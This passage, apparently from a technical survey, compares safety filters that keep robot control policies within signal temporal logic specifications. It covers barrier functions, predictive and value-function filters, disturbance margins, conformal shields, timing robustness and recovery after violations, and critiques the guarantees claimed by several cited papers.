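- An "eventually" whose interval has run out becomes "false".

"Always" works the same way with "and" in place of "or", and becomes "true" when its interval runs out.

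The robot's task starts as $F_{[5,15]}(h(x)\ge 0)$ and has become $F_{[0,7]}(h(x)\ge 0)$ by second 8. If the robot is in the region where $h(x)\ge 0$ at that moment, the formula becomes "true" and the filter stops constraining the robot, whereas a barrier with a fixed arrival time would still constrain it.

In the double-integrator run, the excursion at second 2 creates the obligation $F_{[0,2]}G_{[0,2]}p$. After the observation at second 4, only $G_{[0,1]}p$ remains, to be evaluated from second 5. The filter needs no other information about the past to reject the proposal at second 4.

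Progression also explains why a simple timer works for recurring tasks. If the robot is away from the charger, two steps turn the recharging formula into

$$F_{[0,88]}(\text{charger}) \wedge F_{[0,89]}(\text{charger}) \wedge G_{[0,208]}F_{[0,90]}(\text{charger}).$$

The first condition implies the second, so the program can delete the second. If it simplifies the formula this way at every step, only one deadline remains no matter how long the robot stays away from the charger, and a visit to the charger removes it. Without simplification, the list grows by one entry per step.

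Baird and Coogan also allow rules that refer explicitly to the past. The formula for one of these rules forbids $y$ from being above 1.3 now if it was at least 1.3 at some time two or more seconds ago. The record of the past can grow without limit, but the filter has to store only the time when $y$ first reached 1.3. In the simulation, $y$ exceeded 1.3 only once, for less than two seconds.

Ilyes and colleagues use progression to improve the objective of a model predictive controller, which plans repeatedly but has no policy to correct. Ordinary robustness is a minimum over the whole run, so one close call in the past caps the score of every future plan. In their example, a robot starts 0.1 metres from two obstacles and then has to pass a person. No plan can score above 0.1, so keeping a greater distance from the person doesn't raise the score, and the planned path passes 0.13 metres from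 them. Their measure, robustness-to-go, counts a past condition only as satisfied or violated. They prove that it equals the ordinary robustness of the progressed formula. With it, the planned path stays 0.79 metres from the person.

In 100 simulated runs per method, with a person who moved at random, the success rate rose from 63 to 91 per cent. In a second task, staying near a moving point, it rose from 76 to 99 per cent. The method computes each plan as if the person will stand still, so it gives no guarantee about the complete run. A filter could use the same measure to break ties among plans that start with the same action. Such ties are common because the filter's cost depends only on the first input.

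### Barriers inside a predictive controller

A plan must normally extend at least to the end of the formula's time interval. Charitidou and Dimarogonas, in *Barrier Function-based Model Predictive Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid this with time-varying barriers, which turn a distant deadline into a condition on the current state. For example, if the barrier requires a robot to stay inside a shrinking disc, a robot inside the disc at second 3 is on schedule, and the controller can check this with a plan that ends at second 3.

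Their controller uses two barriers for the same formula. The planning barrier has a high robustness target and applies along the whole plan, but the optimisation may relax it with slack. The terminal barrier has a lower target and is a hard constraint on the last planned state. If the first optimisation has a solution, the later ones do too, because the previous plan can be shifted forward and a barrier QP can supply the extra piece at the end. With this recursive feasibility, the plan can be as short as the designer likes.

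This proof shows that the optimisation remains feasible, but not that the system satisfies the formula. The terminal barrier applies only at the end of each plan, and the next plan can take a different route before the system gets there. For the complete run, the paper proves a lower bound on robustness that depends on the slack. In its simulation that bound is $-0.134$, which would allow a violation, although the run achieved a robustness of at least 0.1. Imposing the terminal barrier along the whole plan would make the formula a hard constraint, and the same shifted plan would still be a solution.

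The method covers linear systems and formulas without "or" or nesting. It needs at least as many inputs as state variables, and the inputs must be able to overpower the system's own motion (its drift) everywhere in the workspace. The simulated system barely meets this condition, with a guaranteed input effect of 5.56 against a worst-case drift of 5.43. The controller should replan every 0.1 seconds, but each computation took 4.74 seconds on average for a system with two state variables.

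The method is a controller, not a filter. Its cost can be any differentiable function, so a designer could include the squared distance between the first input and a policy's proposed input, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Computing the future in advance

A filter can also do its predictions before the robot starts. So, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, compute a function $Q$ that gives the best robustness still achievable after a given history and a given next action:

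$$Q(x_{0:t}, a_t) = \max_{a_{t+1}, a_{t+2}, \dots} \rho_\varphi(x_{0:\infty}).$$

If $Q \ge 0$ for the policy's proposed action, at least one continuation satisfies the formula, so the filter leaves the action unchanged. If $Q < 0$, the proposed action would make the formula impossible to satisfy, so the filter applies the action with the highest $Q$ instead.

That replacement is the best action for the formula rather than the one closest to the proposal. In the running example, both filters intervene at second 4. The predictive filter applies $(0.29, 0.40)$, which keeps most of the upward motion. The value-function filter makes a much larger correction, applying about $(0.49, -0.10)$, which is full speed towards the target. A designer who has $Q$ could also search for the action closest to the proposal with $Q \ge 0$, but this can be difficult if $Q$ is an irregular function of the action.

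A filter that keeps satisfaction possible does not always achieve it. In an example from So and colleagues, a system can move to either of two states, 0 and 1, at any step and must eventually reach 1. The task stays possible forever, so $Q$ never falls below zero, and the filter lets a policy remain in state 0 indefinitely. A deadline prevents this, because at the last step $Q$ is negative for every action except the one that finishes the task. The guarantee therefore covers formulas in which every "until" and "eventually" has a finite interval.

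The paper's demonstrations go beyond this guarantee. Two agents on a grid had to reach a worksite within 60 steps, fetching equipment and a key first, and stay exactly two cells apart. They also had to visit a wood store and a saw repeatedly, with no deadline. With the filter, the agents satisfied the specification even when one of them followed a policy trained only to get coffee or tea. When the filter enforced only the collision and distance rules, the agents blocked each other and failed. A small Crazyflie quadrotor gave a similar result on a reduced specification. The grid results come from individual runs, and a finite run cannot confirm that a robot will repeat a task forever.

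The computation covers a broad class of formulas, including sequences of "until" tasks and recurring visits, but allows only limited nesting inside "always". For example, it excludes "whenever $p_1$ fails, reach $p_2$ and afterwards $p_3$". The main obstacle is the size of the table. The grid problem has four position variables, but a system with fifteen state variables and only ten values for each would need $10^{15}$ entries, even without timers for the deadlines. Reinforcement learning can approximate $Q$ for larger systems, but the approximation error then carries over to the filter.

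### Replacing the clock with a distance

Malik's fixed threshold for a bounded "always" reduces the prediction to a single distance. His two robots must stay 1.7 metres apart so that they never come within 1 metre of each other. The threshold is calculated as if they were driving straight at each other. If they drive side by side 1.2 metres apart, a predictive filter given both plans can leave them alone, but a filter using the fixed threshold cannot. As Malik notes, the running filter also enforces the 1.7 metres permanently, although the formula covers only 0.35 seconds.

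The general theorem obtains the required margin $m$ from the time $\tau$ by solving

$$\tau = \int_0^{m} \frac{ds}{\alpha(s)},$$

where $\alpha$ bounds how fast the distance to a violation can shrink. Under the paper's own assumption that $\alpha$ is locally Lipschitz and zero at zero, this integral is infinite for every positive $m$, so no margin solves the equation. The example works because it uses a constant closing speed instead.

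The threshold has the advantage of not depending on a clock. A time-varying barrier gives wrong results if the robots' clocks disagree or jump. Malik illustrates this with a simulated crash after one robot's clock jumps back from 2.0 to 1.1 seconds. But according to the printed formula, the time-varying threshold in that example falls from 1.7 to 1 metre within the first 0.35 seconds and then stays there, so the jump doesn't affect it.

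In 30 simulated runs with communication delays of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the mean separation fell to about 0.78 metres with the time-varying barrier and about 1.5 metres with the fixed one. The 1.5 metres is below the fixed barrier filter's threshold, so the delay used up part of the margin. The comparison favours the fixed barrier because, for most of the run, it requires 1.7 metres of separation and the time-varying barrier requires only 1 metre. Giving the time-varying barrier the same extra margin would be a fairer test of whether removing the time dependence matters.

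### Choosing between a barrier and a prediction

| Method | Formulas | Dynamics | Reported computing time | Freedom left to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying barrier with a QP | Single deadlines and durations joined by "and"; others need extra constructions | Control-affine, with a valid barrier | 5 ms with 15 state variables | Depends on the barrier, which usually fixes the arrival time |
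| Fixed margin (Malik) | Bounded "always" | Known limit on closing speed | Under 7 ms per robot with 50 robots | Full margin required at all times |
| Mixed-integer prediction (Baird and Coogan) | Bounded formulas, including nested ones and "or" | Linear, discrete time | 10 to 49 ms with 2 state variables | Any action that leaves a plan ending in the terminal set |
| Barrier-based prediction (Charitidou and Dimarogonas) | Single operators joined by "and" | Linear, at least as many inputs as states | 4.7 s with 2 state variables | Not tested with a policy |
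| Value function (So and colleagues) | Many combinations of "until" and "always"; deadlines needed for the guarantee | Any, with few state variables | Mostly before the run | Any action until satisfaction would become impossible |

The times come from different computers and tasks, so they only indicate orders of magnitude. Autenrieb and colleagues ran both kinds of filter on the same quadrotor task. The predictive filter took about 80 times as long per step but made less than half the total correction.

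The choice between a barrier and a predictive filter often depends on the formula. A barrier is simple and fast for "reach this region by second 15 and stay in the workspace". For "whenever the temperature leaves its range, it must return within two seconds", a designer would have to build timers and switching rules around a barrier, whereas a predictive filter can use the formula as written. Prediction also suits tasks in which options can disappear, because the solver rejects an action that leads to a dead end if the plan extends far enough to include it.

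The dynamics can rule out either approach. Mixed-integer programs work well for linear models, but a nonlinear model makes the problem nonconvex, and the solver may then fail to find a plan even when one exists. A barrier QP can handle strongly nonlinear dynamics, but only if the designer can find a barrier that is valid under the input limits. If a good backup controller exists, the backup barriers of Zhang and colleagues are a compromise, since they simulate one future instead of searching through many.

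Leaving the policy free to choose its actions matters most when the policy is good and the filter should rarely interfere. A predictive filter can accept any action after which some plan still meets the requirement, and it detects when a task is complete. However, it may intervene so late that it has to run the actuators at their limit, with no reserve for disturbances. Designers can avoid this by planning with a top speed below the real one or with an earlier deadline. For a large pretrained policy that samples its actions, they can also reshape the sampling distribution instead of correcting a single action.

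A designer can combine the two approaches by using a barrier's allowed set as the terminal set of a short plan. The barrier then has to be valid only in a small region where it is easy to derive, and the plan lets the filter handle states outside that region. The filter should also store its latest plan. If the solver runs out of time at the next step, the second input of that plan is still a safe action under the model.

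## What happens when the model is wrong

Every filter described so far relies on a model of how the system responds to its inputs. If the model is wrong, the robot can fall behind schedule even though the QP has a solution at every step. How far behind it falls depends on how much spare speed the barrier leaves for catching up.

### A drift that the filter does not know about

Suppose a steady current pushes the robot in the running example away from its target at 0.1 units per second, and the filter's model omits this current. The robot's top speed is 0.5 units per second, the policy always proposes standing still, and $\alpha(b) = b$, including for negative $b$.

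With the gradual barrier $b = 10 - t/3 - \|x-(10,0)\|$, the robot starts on the edge of the allowed disc. The filter requires $u_1 \ge 1/3 - b$ and applies exactly that speed, but the robot approaches the target 0.1 units per second more slowly:

$$\dot b = -\tfrac13 + \left(\tfrac13 - b\right) - 0.1 = -b - 0.1, \qquad b(t) = -0.1\left(1 - e^{-t}\right).$$

The robot falls 0.1 units behind the disc's edge within a few seconds and finishes 0.1 units outside the target region. The lag stops growing because the filter measures the position at every step. Once $b = -0.1$, the filter commands a speed of 0.433, which cancels the drift. A robot that drove at a speed of $1/3$ without measuring its position would finish 1.5 units outside.

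The largest workable barrier, $b = 12.5 - t/2 - \|x-(10,0)\|$, does worse. The filter doesn't change the policy's actions for the first 3.3 seconds, and by second 5.1 the robot has used up its spare time. From then on the filter requires the full speed of 0.5, but the drift cuts the robot's real speed to 0.4. The robot can't go any faster to make up the difference, so the QP has no solution. Even if the robot drives at full speed for the remaining 9.9 seconds, it finishes about 1.0 units outside.

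The task itself is still possible, because a robot with a net speed of 0.4 can cover 6 units in 15 seconds and needs only 5. A designer who knows about the drift can use

$$b = 11 - 0.4t - \|x-(10,0)\|,$$

which is the barrier that a backup controller with a speed of 0.4 produced earlier. The constraint needs the drift too (the filter of Yüksel and colleagues leaves it out) and becomes $u_1 - 0.1 - 0.4 \ge -\alpha(b)$ on the axis.

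| Barrier | Drift included in the design | Longest time the robot may hold its starting position | Final distance outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1/3 | No | 0 s | 0.1 |
| Slope 1/2 | No | 5 s | 1.0 |
| Slope 0.4 | Yes | 2.5 s | 0 |

Designing for the drift restores the guarantee, but it halves the time in which the policy can do something else, even on days with no current.

### How each error enters the barrier condition

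Let the real system be $dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + w$, where $w$ is a disturbance, and let the filter use the approximations $\hat f$ and $\hat g$. The barrier's real rate of change differs from the one in the QP by

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}^{\top}\Big(w + \big(f - \hat f\big) + \big(g - \hat g\big)u\Big).$$

A disturbance acts regardless of what the robot does, while the effect of an error in $g$ grows with the input. Other errors don't fit this expression. A wrong state estimate makes the filter evaluate the whole condition at the wrong state, and a fault can remove the input that the condition relies on.

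| Error | Effect | Result for the gradual barrier in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | $b$ falls faster than the model predicts | Drift of 0.1: ends 0.1 outside |
| Wrong dynamics | The same, in proportion to the input | Robot moves at 80% of the commanded speed: ends 0.08 outside |
| Wrong state estimate | The filter protects the estimated position | Estimate 0.5 units too close to the target: ends 0.5 outside |
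| Delay | $b$ changes before the action takes effect | Delay of 0.2 s: $b$ can be up to 0.17 lower than the filter assumed |
| Actuator fault | The required input no longer exists | Top speed falls to 0.25 at second 6, with the robot on the disc's edge: ends 0.75 outside |

Sampling acts like a short delay, and the step-by-step bound given earlier covers it.

A steeper $\alpha$ reduces only some of these errors. If $\alpha(r) = \gamma r$, the drift has size $D$, and the estimate is off by $\delta$, the robot can end up $D/\gamma + \delta$ outside the region. Raising $\gamma$ shrinks the first term but not the second, because the filter cannot measure the estimation error and so cannot correct it.

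No choice of $\alpha$ helps with the fault either. Once its top speed has halved to 0.25, the robot can reach the region on time only from within $5 + 0.25(15 - t)$ units of the target's centre. Even at full original speed from the start, the robot gets that close only at second 5. No filter can therefore protect the task if the speed halves before second 5, and a filter that protects it from second 5 onwards leaves the policy no freedom until then.

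### Margins for the worst case

If the designer knows a bound $D$ on the disturbance, the barrier condition can include the worst direction it could take:

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) + \frac{\partial b}{\partial t} \ge -\alpha(b) + \left\|\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}\right\| D.$$

The stricter condition is still linear in $u$, so the filter is still a QP. The guarantee holds for every disturbance within the bound, as long as some admissible input satisfies this condition.

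Often nobody knows $D$. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a margin that does not depend on it. They consider errors in the applied input, so that the system receives $u + e$ instead of $u$. Let $y$ be the length of $g(x)^{\top}\,\partial b/\partial x$, which measures how strongly the input affects the barrier. One of their margins is $c_1 y + c_2 y^2$, with positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. An input error of size $e$ can reduce $\dot b$ by at most $ey$, and for every $y \ge 0$

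$$c_1 y + c_2 y^2 - e y \;\ge\; -\frac{\max(0,\, e - c_1)^2}{4c_2}.$$

If the error is at most $c_1$, the right side is zero and the original set stays invariant. If the error is larger, the state stays in a somewhat larger set, whose size the right side determines. The designer can build the filter without knowing $e$ but has to know it to tell which guarantee applies.

The paper treats fixed sets, but the calculation carries over to moving ones because the input error doesn't affect $\partial b/\partial t$. When the robot must reach a region by a deadline, the guarantee for the larger set isn't enough, because a robot that reaches only the slightly larger disc has failed the formula. The designer therefore has to shrink the target region beforehand by the amount the set grows.

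Input limits restrict how large the extra margin can be. Without them, every valid barrier can include it. In the running example, $y = 1$, so a robot on the edge of the gradual disc must drive at $1/3 + c_1 + c_2$. The speed limit is 0.5, so the total margin $c_1 + c_2$ can be at most 0.167.

Nanayakkara and her co-authors use the same result to handle a wrong state estimate. The controller computes its action from the estimated state, and the difference between that action and the one it would compute from the real state is an input error. If the controller's output changes by at most $L_k$ for each unit of change in the state, an estimation error of $\delta$ causes an input error of at most $L_k\delta$. The original set is therefore invariant for $\delta \le c_1/L_k$. Very large constants are counterproductive because they make the controller more sensitive, which raises $L_k$.

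With a learned policy, $L_k$ includes the sensitivity of the neural network, which can be large, so the bound may be of little use. An older method, the measurement-robust barrier, avoids this by subtracting a margin that covers every state within $\delta$ of the estimate, whatever rule produced the action. But it requires a known $\delta$, and its margin includes the norm of $u$, so the problem is no longer a QP. Nanayakkara and colleagues also show that such a barrier can fail to exist for systems that have an ordinary barrier.

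In simulations, a wheeled robot had to stay in a corridor while an adversarial error made it seem closer to the middle than it was. The ordinary barrier failed at an error of 0.1. With a margin set by $c_1 = c_2 = 2$, the robot tolerated considerably larger errors, but at an error of 0.1 it stayed close to the middle of the corridor instead of following its reference path. A margin this large could prevent a robot from reaching a target near the edge of the allowed region.

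### How much disturbance a finished controller tolerates

In *Disturbance Bounds for Signal Temporal Logic Task Satisfaction*, Akella and Ames (2021) take a given controller and formula and compute a disturbance size below which the formula still holds. They cover the basic fragment of single temporal operators joined by "and".

For "always" from time 0, they look at every state in the allowed set and find the largest disturbance that the barrier condition can absorb there. The smallest of these values over the whole set is the bound. For the other operators they use the robustness of the undisturbed run:

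$$\delta = \frac{\Delta}{L_\rho\, T\, e^{L_f T}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the lowest robustness over all starting states, $T$ is the end of the operator's interval, $L_\rho$ bounds how fast the robustness changes as the path moves, and $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the controlled system. The exponential is a worst-case estimate of how far two trajectories can separate.

The bound works well in the running example if the controller commands $(0.5, 0)$ for the full 15 seconds. The robot ends 2.5 units from the target's centre, so $\Delta = 2.5$. The command never changes, so $L_f = 0$, and the bound is $2.5/15 = 0.167$. This is exact, because a stronger opposing drift would reduce the net speed below the required $1/3$. Feedback usually makes a robot less vulnerable to drift, but a controller with feedback has $L_f > 0$, and the formula treats any sensitivity to the state as if it drove trajectories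 apart. At $L_f = 0.2$ and the same robustness, the bound therefore falls by a factor of 20 to 0.008.

In the paper's case study, a simulated Segway must stay nearly upright for two seconds and bring its state close to zero at some point during that time. The disturbance bound is 0.89 for staying upright and 0.01 for bringing the state close to zero, so the bound for the whole task is 0.01. The Segway satisfied the corresponding requirement in 1,000 runs with random disturbances up to each bound.

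The 0.01 figure assumes $L_f \le 1$, which cannot hold for this system. The rate of change of position is velocity, which alone makes $L_f$ at least 1. A controller that stabilises the Segway must also make an acceleration depend on a velocity, which pushes $L_f$ above 1. With $L_f = 3$, the bound would be about 0.00025. The 1,000 successful runs suggest that the Segway tolerates 0.01, but they are random tests and don't replace the missing proof.

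### Estimating the disturbance while the robot moves

A worst-case margin treats every moment as if the largest possible current were flowing. A disturbance observer is an algorithm that compares how the robot moved with how the model says it should have moved, and attributes the difference to a disturbance. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, combine such an observer with backup barriers. They assume known bounds $\delta_d$ on the size of the disturbance and $\delta_v$ on how fast it changes. For an observer with gain $\lambda$, the estimation error after $t$ seconds is at most

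$$\bar e(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,\delta_d + \frac{\delta_v}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right).$$

The filter predicts the backup trajectory with the estimated disturbance and keeps a margin for the remaining error.

Take the running example with a constant drift of unknown direction and a size of at most 0.1. With $\hat d$ as the estimated drift away from the target, the robot may be up to

$$5 + \big(0.5 - \hat d - \bar e(t)\big)(15 - t)$$

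units from the target's centre. At the start the filter knows nothing and allows 11 units. Suppose there is in fact no drift and $\lambda = 2$. After one second the error bound is down to 0.014 and the filter allows 11.8 units, nearly the 12 units it would allow if it knew that the water was still. The policy recovers almost all of its 5 seconds of waiting time. If the full drift of 0.1 is present, the estimate confirms it and the policy keeps its 2.5 seconds.

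Estimating the drift helps only if the drift stays the same until the deadline. Over $\tau$ seconds, the disturbance can change by $\delta_v\tau$. If the current can change by 0.02 units per second each second, in ten seconds it could differ from the estimate by 0.2 units per second, which is more than the original bound. In that case, even an accurate estimate helps little with a distant deadline, and the designer should use the worst-case margin.

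In a simulation of a double integrator with a disturbance of at most 0.08, an ordinary backup barrier violated its constraint. A worst-case design and a version with an observer both satisfied it, and the version with the observer allowed higher speeds. The filter's quadratic program can become infeasible, and the controller then switches to the backup. The method protects fixed sets, so enforcing a deadline would also require the shrinking horizon of Zhang and colleagues.

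*Disturbance Rejection Control under Nested Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Peng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) works directly with STL and assumes that a bound exists, but does not need to know it. It builds its barrier from a tree of formulas, like the temporal logic tree of Yu and colleagues but without reachable sets. Each operator contributes a linearly falling allowance that starts when its parent's allowance reaches zero. The method unrolls an "eventually" inside an "always" into visits at fixed times.

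To handle the disturbance, the controller simulates a copy $\hat x$ of the robot and pulls it towards the measured state:

$$\frac{d\hat x}{dt} = f(x) + g(x)u + \lambda(x - \hat x).$$

In the running example with a drift of 0.1 and $\lambda = 10$, the gap between the robot and its copy settles at 0.01. Multiplying the gap by $\lambda$ estimates the drift to within 5 per cent after 0.3 seconds. The QP constrains a lowered barrier $b(\hat x, t) - \eta$, and the controller adapts $\eta$ so that this value always stays below $b(x,t)$. If the lowered barrier is non-negative, $b(x,t)$ is too.

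The claim that no bound is necessary assumes unlimited inputs. If the drift in the running example were 0.2, the robot could cover at most 4.5 of the 5 units in time with any estimator. The proof also assumes that the error of one internal estimate stays bounded. The paper's estimator meets this condition only if the control effort is bounded, but the QP in the theorem doesn't limit the input.

The evidence is one simulated run of a wheeled robot over 24 seconds, with a constant disturbance in one direction and an oscillating one in the other. The task had five parts, three of them nested, and the robot completed them all under limits on its speed and turning rate. The run shows the construction can work, but it did not include a learned policy whose actions the barrier had to correct.

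### Barriers on a learned model

When no model exists, the robot can learn one from data, as in *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* by Liu, Nishioka and Belta. They train one neural network for $f$ and another for $g$, which keeps the model linear in the input so that it can be used in a barrier condition. A third network, with a memory, learns the policy by maximising expected robustness on the learned model. Training alternates between improving the model and improving the policy, and each new policy provides data from the states it visits.

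The method judges how far to trust the model by switching off random parts of the two networks and repeating the prediction several times. If the predictions disagree, the model is uncertain at that state, and the barrier condition takes the spread into account. The spread is a useful warning but not a bound like $D$, because all the predictions come from the same data and can agree and still be wrong.

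The formula has a task part, which may be any STL formula, and a safety part, which is a list of "always" conditions. Only the safety part gets barriers, and only the policy's training enforces the task part during a run. When a barrier becomes negative, the robot stops and the trial ends, so the robot misses any deadline it has not yet met. Because the barriers come directly from the safety conditions, the robot has already violated one by then, unless the designer built in a margin. The first data set also comes from random actions taken without any barrier.

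### A conformal shield for an aircraft throttle

Conformal prediction derives a margin from observed errors instead of an assumed bound. Suppose a designer has 99 prediction errors from held-out data. If a new error is exchangeable with these (any ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely), there is at least a 70 per cent probability that it is no larger than the 70th smallest of the 99. This holds for any predictor and any distribution of errors.

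Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, build a safety filter on this idea. Their policy controls the throttle of a simulated F-16 and has to track a commanded airspeed, normally 500 feet per second. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The simulation covers only the airspeed and the engine's lag and holds the rest of the aircraft in straight, level flight. Each run lasts 60 seconds, with ten control steps per second. The formula requires the airspeed to stay within 5 per cent of the commanded value for the last 10 seconds:

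$$G_{[50,60]}\left(\left|\frac{V - V_{\text{cmd}}}{V_{\text{cmd}}}\right| \le 0.05\right).$$

The filter predicts the next airspeed with a linear function of the current airspeed, the engine state and the throttle. It places an interval around the prediction, sized by the 70 per cent quantile of the held-out errors, repeats the prediction for six steps and computes the lowest robustness within the intervals. Among the throttle settings that the engine can reach in one step, it looks for one that keeps this lowest robustness positive. If there is none, it uses the setting that makes it highest.

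The authors compared it with the policy alone and with a simpler shield that only limits how fast the throttle may change, without evaluating the formula. They ran each controller 20 times in four scenarios. The harder scenarios add noise, delay, a throttle limit, a different aerodynamic model and a jump in the commanded speed, and tighten the formula.

| Scenario | Band and final window | Policy alone | Rate limiter | Conformal shield |
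|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5%, 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 4%, 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3%, 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | 2%, 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

In the strong scenario, these percentages correspond to 12 successful runs out of 20 for the policy alone, 15 for the rate-limited version and 19 for the conformal one. The conformal version's improvement over the policy alone is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02), but its improvement over the rate-limited version could well be (p ≈ 0.18). The experiment therefore does not establish that the conformal intervals add any benefit beyond that of smooth throttle movements. The shield also slows the aircraft's response. After the commanded speed changed from 500 to 450 feet per second, the policy alone settled in 2.3 seconds, the rate-limited version in 4.7 and the conformal one in 6.3.

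The paper describes the 95 per cent as showing a strong probabilistic guarantee, but conformal prediction doesn't provide one here, for several reasons.

The 70 per cent coverage applies to a single prediction one step ahead. Over six steps, each of which could fail with a probability of 30 per cent, the failure probabilities add up to 180 per cent, so there is no useful guarantee for the whole look-ahead. Covering all six steps with 95 per cent probability by this method would require about 99.2 per cent coverage for each interval, and errors calibrated for predictions two to six steps ahead. The formula's final window is longer than this look-ahead, at 50 steps.

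The calibration data come from the policy flying without a shield under nominal conditions. The shield changes which states and throttle settings occur, and the strong scenario also changes the aircraft, so the new errors are not exchangeable with the old ones. A known remedy widens the intervals to allow for a limited shift between the two distributions, but it needs a bound on that shift. The algorithm lists this step as optional, and the paper gives no such bound for its scenarios.

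The look-ahead is also only 0.6 seconds long. At second 45 it does not reach the final window, and the paper doesn't explain how the shield evaluates the formula until it does. This leaves a promising empirical result on a small system, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate of about 75 to almost 100 per cent.

To get a guarantee for complete runs, a designer can calibrate on complete runs. This involves flying the filtered system many times under the conditions of its intended use, recording one number for each run, such as its robustness, and taking the quantile of those numbers. The resulting guarantee covers the whole formula, but any later change to the filter or the policy requires new runs.

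### Errors in timing

A robot that runs late can violate a formula even if it stays on its planned path. Temporal robustness measures how far a trajectory can shift in time, earlier or later, and still satisfy the formula. In the earlier example, the robot drives along the axis at half a unit per second, turns around after 12 seconds, and is in the target region from second 10 to second 14. Its spatial robustness is 1. It can be up to 5 seconds late and still enter the region by the deadline, so its temporal robustness is 5 seconds.

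It cannot be 5 seconds late and one unit off course at the same time. At the deadline, the delayed robot would only just have reached the edge of the region, and any displacement would put it outside. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, therefore replace the two separate numbers with the set of combinations that the trajectory tolerates jointly. For this path, a displacement of $r$ units leaves room for a delay of $5 - 2r$ seconds, for $r$ up to 1:

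| Displacement the path tolerates | Delay it tolerates at the same time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 s |
| 0.5 | 4 s |
| 1 | 3 s |

Each row is Pareto optimal, which means that neither number can increase without a decrease in the other.

Their definition also lets each component of the signal shift by a different amount. This matters when several robots have their own clocks. Suppose one robot leaves a junction at second 10 and another enters it at second 12. If both are late by the same amount, they are never in the junction together, however large the delay. But if the first is one second late and the second is one second early, the first leaves just as the second enters. The temporal robustness of "never both in the junction" is therefore one second.

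These measures apply to a trajectory that already exists, but the designer must set a filter's margins in advance. If every clock and delay error is at most $\tau$, the designer can shorten the interval of an "eventually" by $\tau$ at both ends and lengthen the interval of an "always" by the same amount. In the running example with $\tau = 1$, the robot must arrive between seconds 6 and 14. The largest workable barrier becomes $12 - t/2 - \|x-(10,0)\|$, and the robot can wait 4 seconds instead of 5.

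A bounded speed also lets a designer convert a delay into a distance. If the filter's clock is one second slow, the disc is too large by the distance its edge moves in a second, which is 0.33 units for the gradual barrier and 0.5 for the most permissive one. Schön and Lindemann point out that this conversion does not work for signals in general, because a one-second shift barely changes a slow signal but can completely change a fast one.

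For a constant, known delay, predicting the robot's state works better than adding a margin. The filter stores the actions it has already sent, uses the model to predict the state the robot will be in when the next action takes effect, and solves the QP for that state.

### Returning after a violation

Sooner or later a disturbance exceeds its bound and $b$ becomes negative. A negative $b$ doesn't necessarily mean that the robot has violated the formula. In the running example with the gradual barrier and the unknown drift, $b$ is negative from the start, which means the robot is behind schedule, but it still has 15 seconds to arrive and can catch up.

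The ordinary barrier condition sets no time for catching up. An exact-time recovery barrier does, by using a gain that grows as a chosen recovery time $T$ approaches:

$$\dot b \ge -\frac{c}{T - t}\, b, \qquad c \ge 1.$$

If the model is right and the robot does only what the condition demands, then

$$b(t) = b(t_0)\left(\frac{T - t}{T - t_0}\right)^{c},$$

which reaches zero exactly at $T$. For $c = 1$ the robot makes up its lag at a constant rate. A larger $c$ demands more speed at first and less later.

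The growing gain also removes the error from the drift. With an unmodelled drift $D$, the equation becomes $\dot b = -cb/(T-t) - D$. For $c > 1$, its solution still goes to zero at $T$. In the running example with $D = 0.1$, $c = 3$, $T = 15$ and a robot that starts on the disc's edge,

$$b(t) = -0.05\left(s - \frac{s^3}{15^2}\right), \qquad s = 15 - t.$$

The robot falls up to 0.29 units behind, about three times as far as with the fixed gain, and then catches up and reaches the edge of the region at second 15. The filter commands at most $1/3 + 0.15 = 0.483$, which is within the speed limit. With $c = 2$ the command would rise to 0.533, above the limit, and the robot would be too slow. The method doesn't require knowledge of the drift, but it does require spare speed, and the most permissive barrier leaves none.

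The gain can't be infinitely large, because a large gain amplifies measurement noise and makes a sampled controller overshoot. If the designer caps the gain at 6, which it reaches half a second before the deadline, the robot ends up about 0.02 units outside the target region. Shrinking the region by that amount compensates for this error.

Some violations become unavoidable before the deadline. If the top speed falls to 0.25 at second 6, when the robot is on the edge of the gradual disc and 8 units from the target's centre, it needs another 12 seconds to reach the target and arrives at second 18. A filter that detects the fault can compute this immediately and warn an operator nine seconds before the deadline. It can then set $T = 18$ and enforce the weaker formula $F_{[5,18]}(h(x) \ge 0)$. The original formula is still violated, and the robot has three fewer seconds for its later tasks,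 so the designer's check that they all fit has to be rerun.

How much a late recovery helps depends on the formula. A robot that misses a visit to the charger but still has power can recharge and resume its schedule. It cannot undo entering a forbidden zone, and a quick exit only limits its time there. Some formulas include recovery, such as Baird and Coogan's rule that a quantity must return to its band within two seconds of leaving it and then stay there for two more. If the system's input directly controls that quantity's rate of change, a recovery barrier with $T$ set to two seconds after the exit enforces the return, and an ordinary barrier for "always" then keeps the quantity in the band.

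## Filtering large pretrained robot policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the red blocks in the box", and outputs robot actions. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of actions, and some VLAs generate actions in a similar way. Retraining such models is expensive, so an external filter is attractive. The filtering loop stays the same, but these models cause problems that small policies rarely do.

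### Chunks, unfamiliar states and camera images

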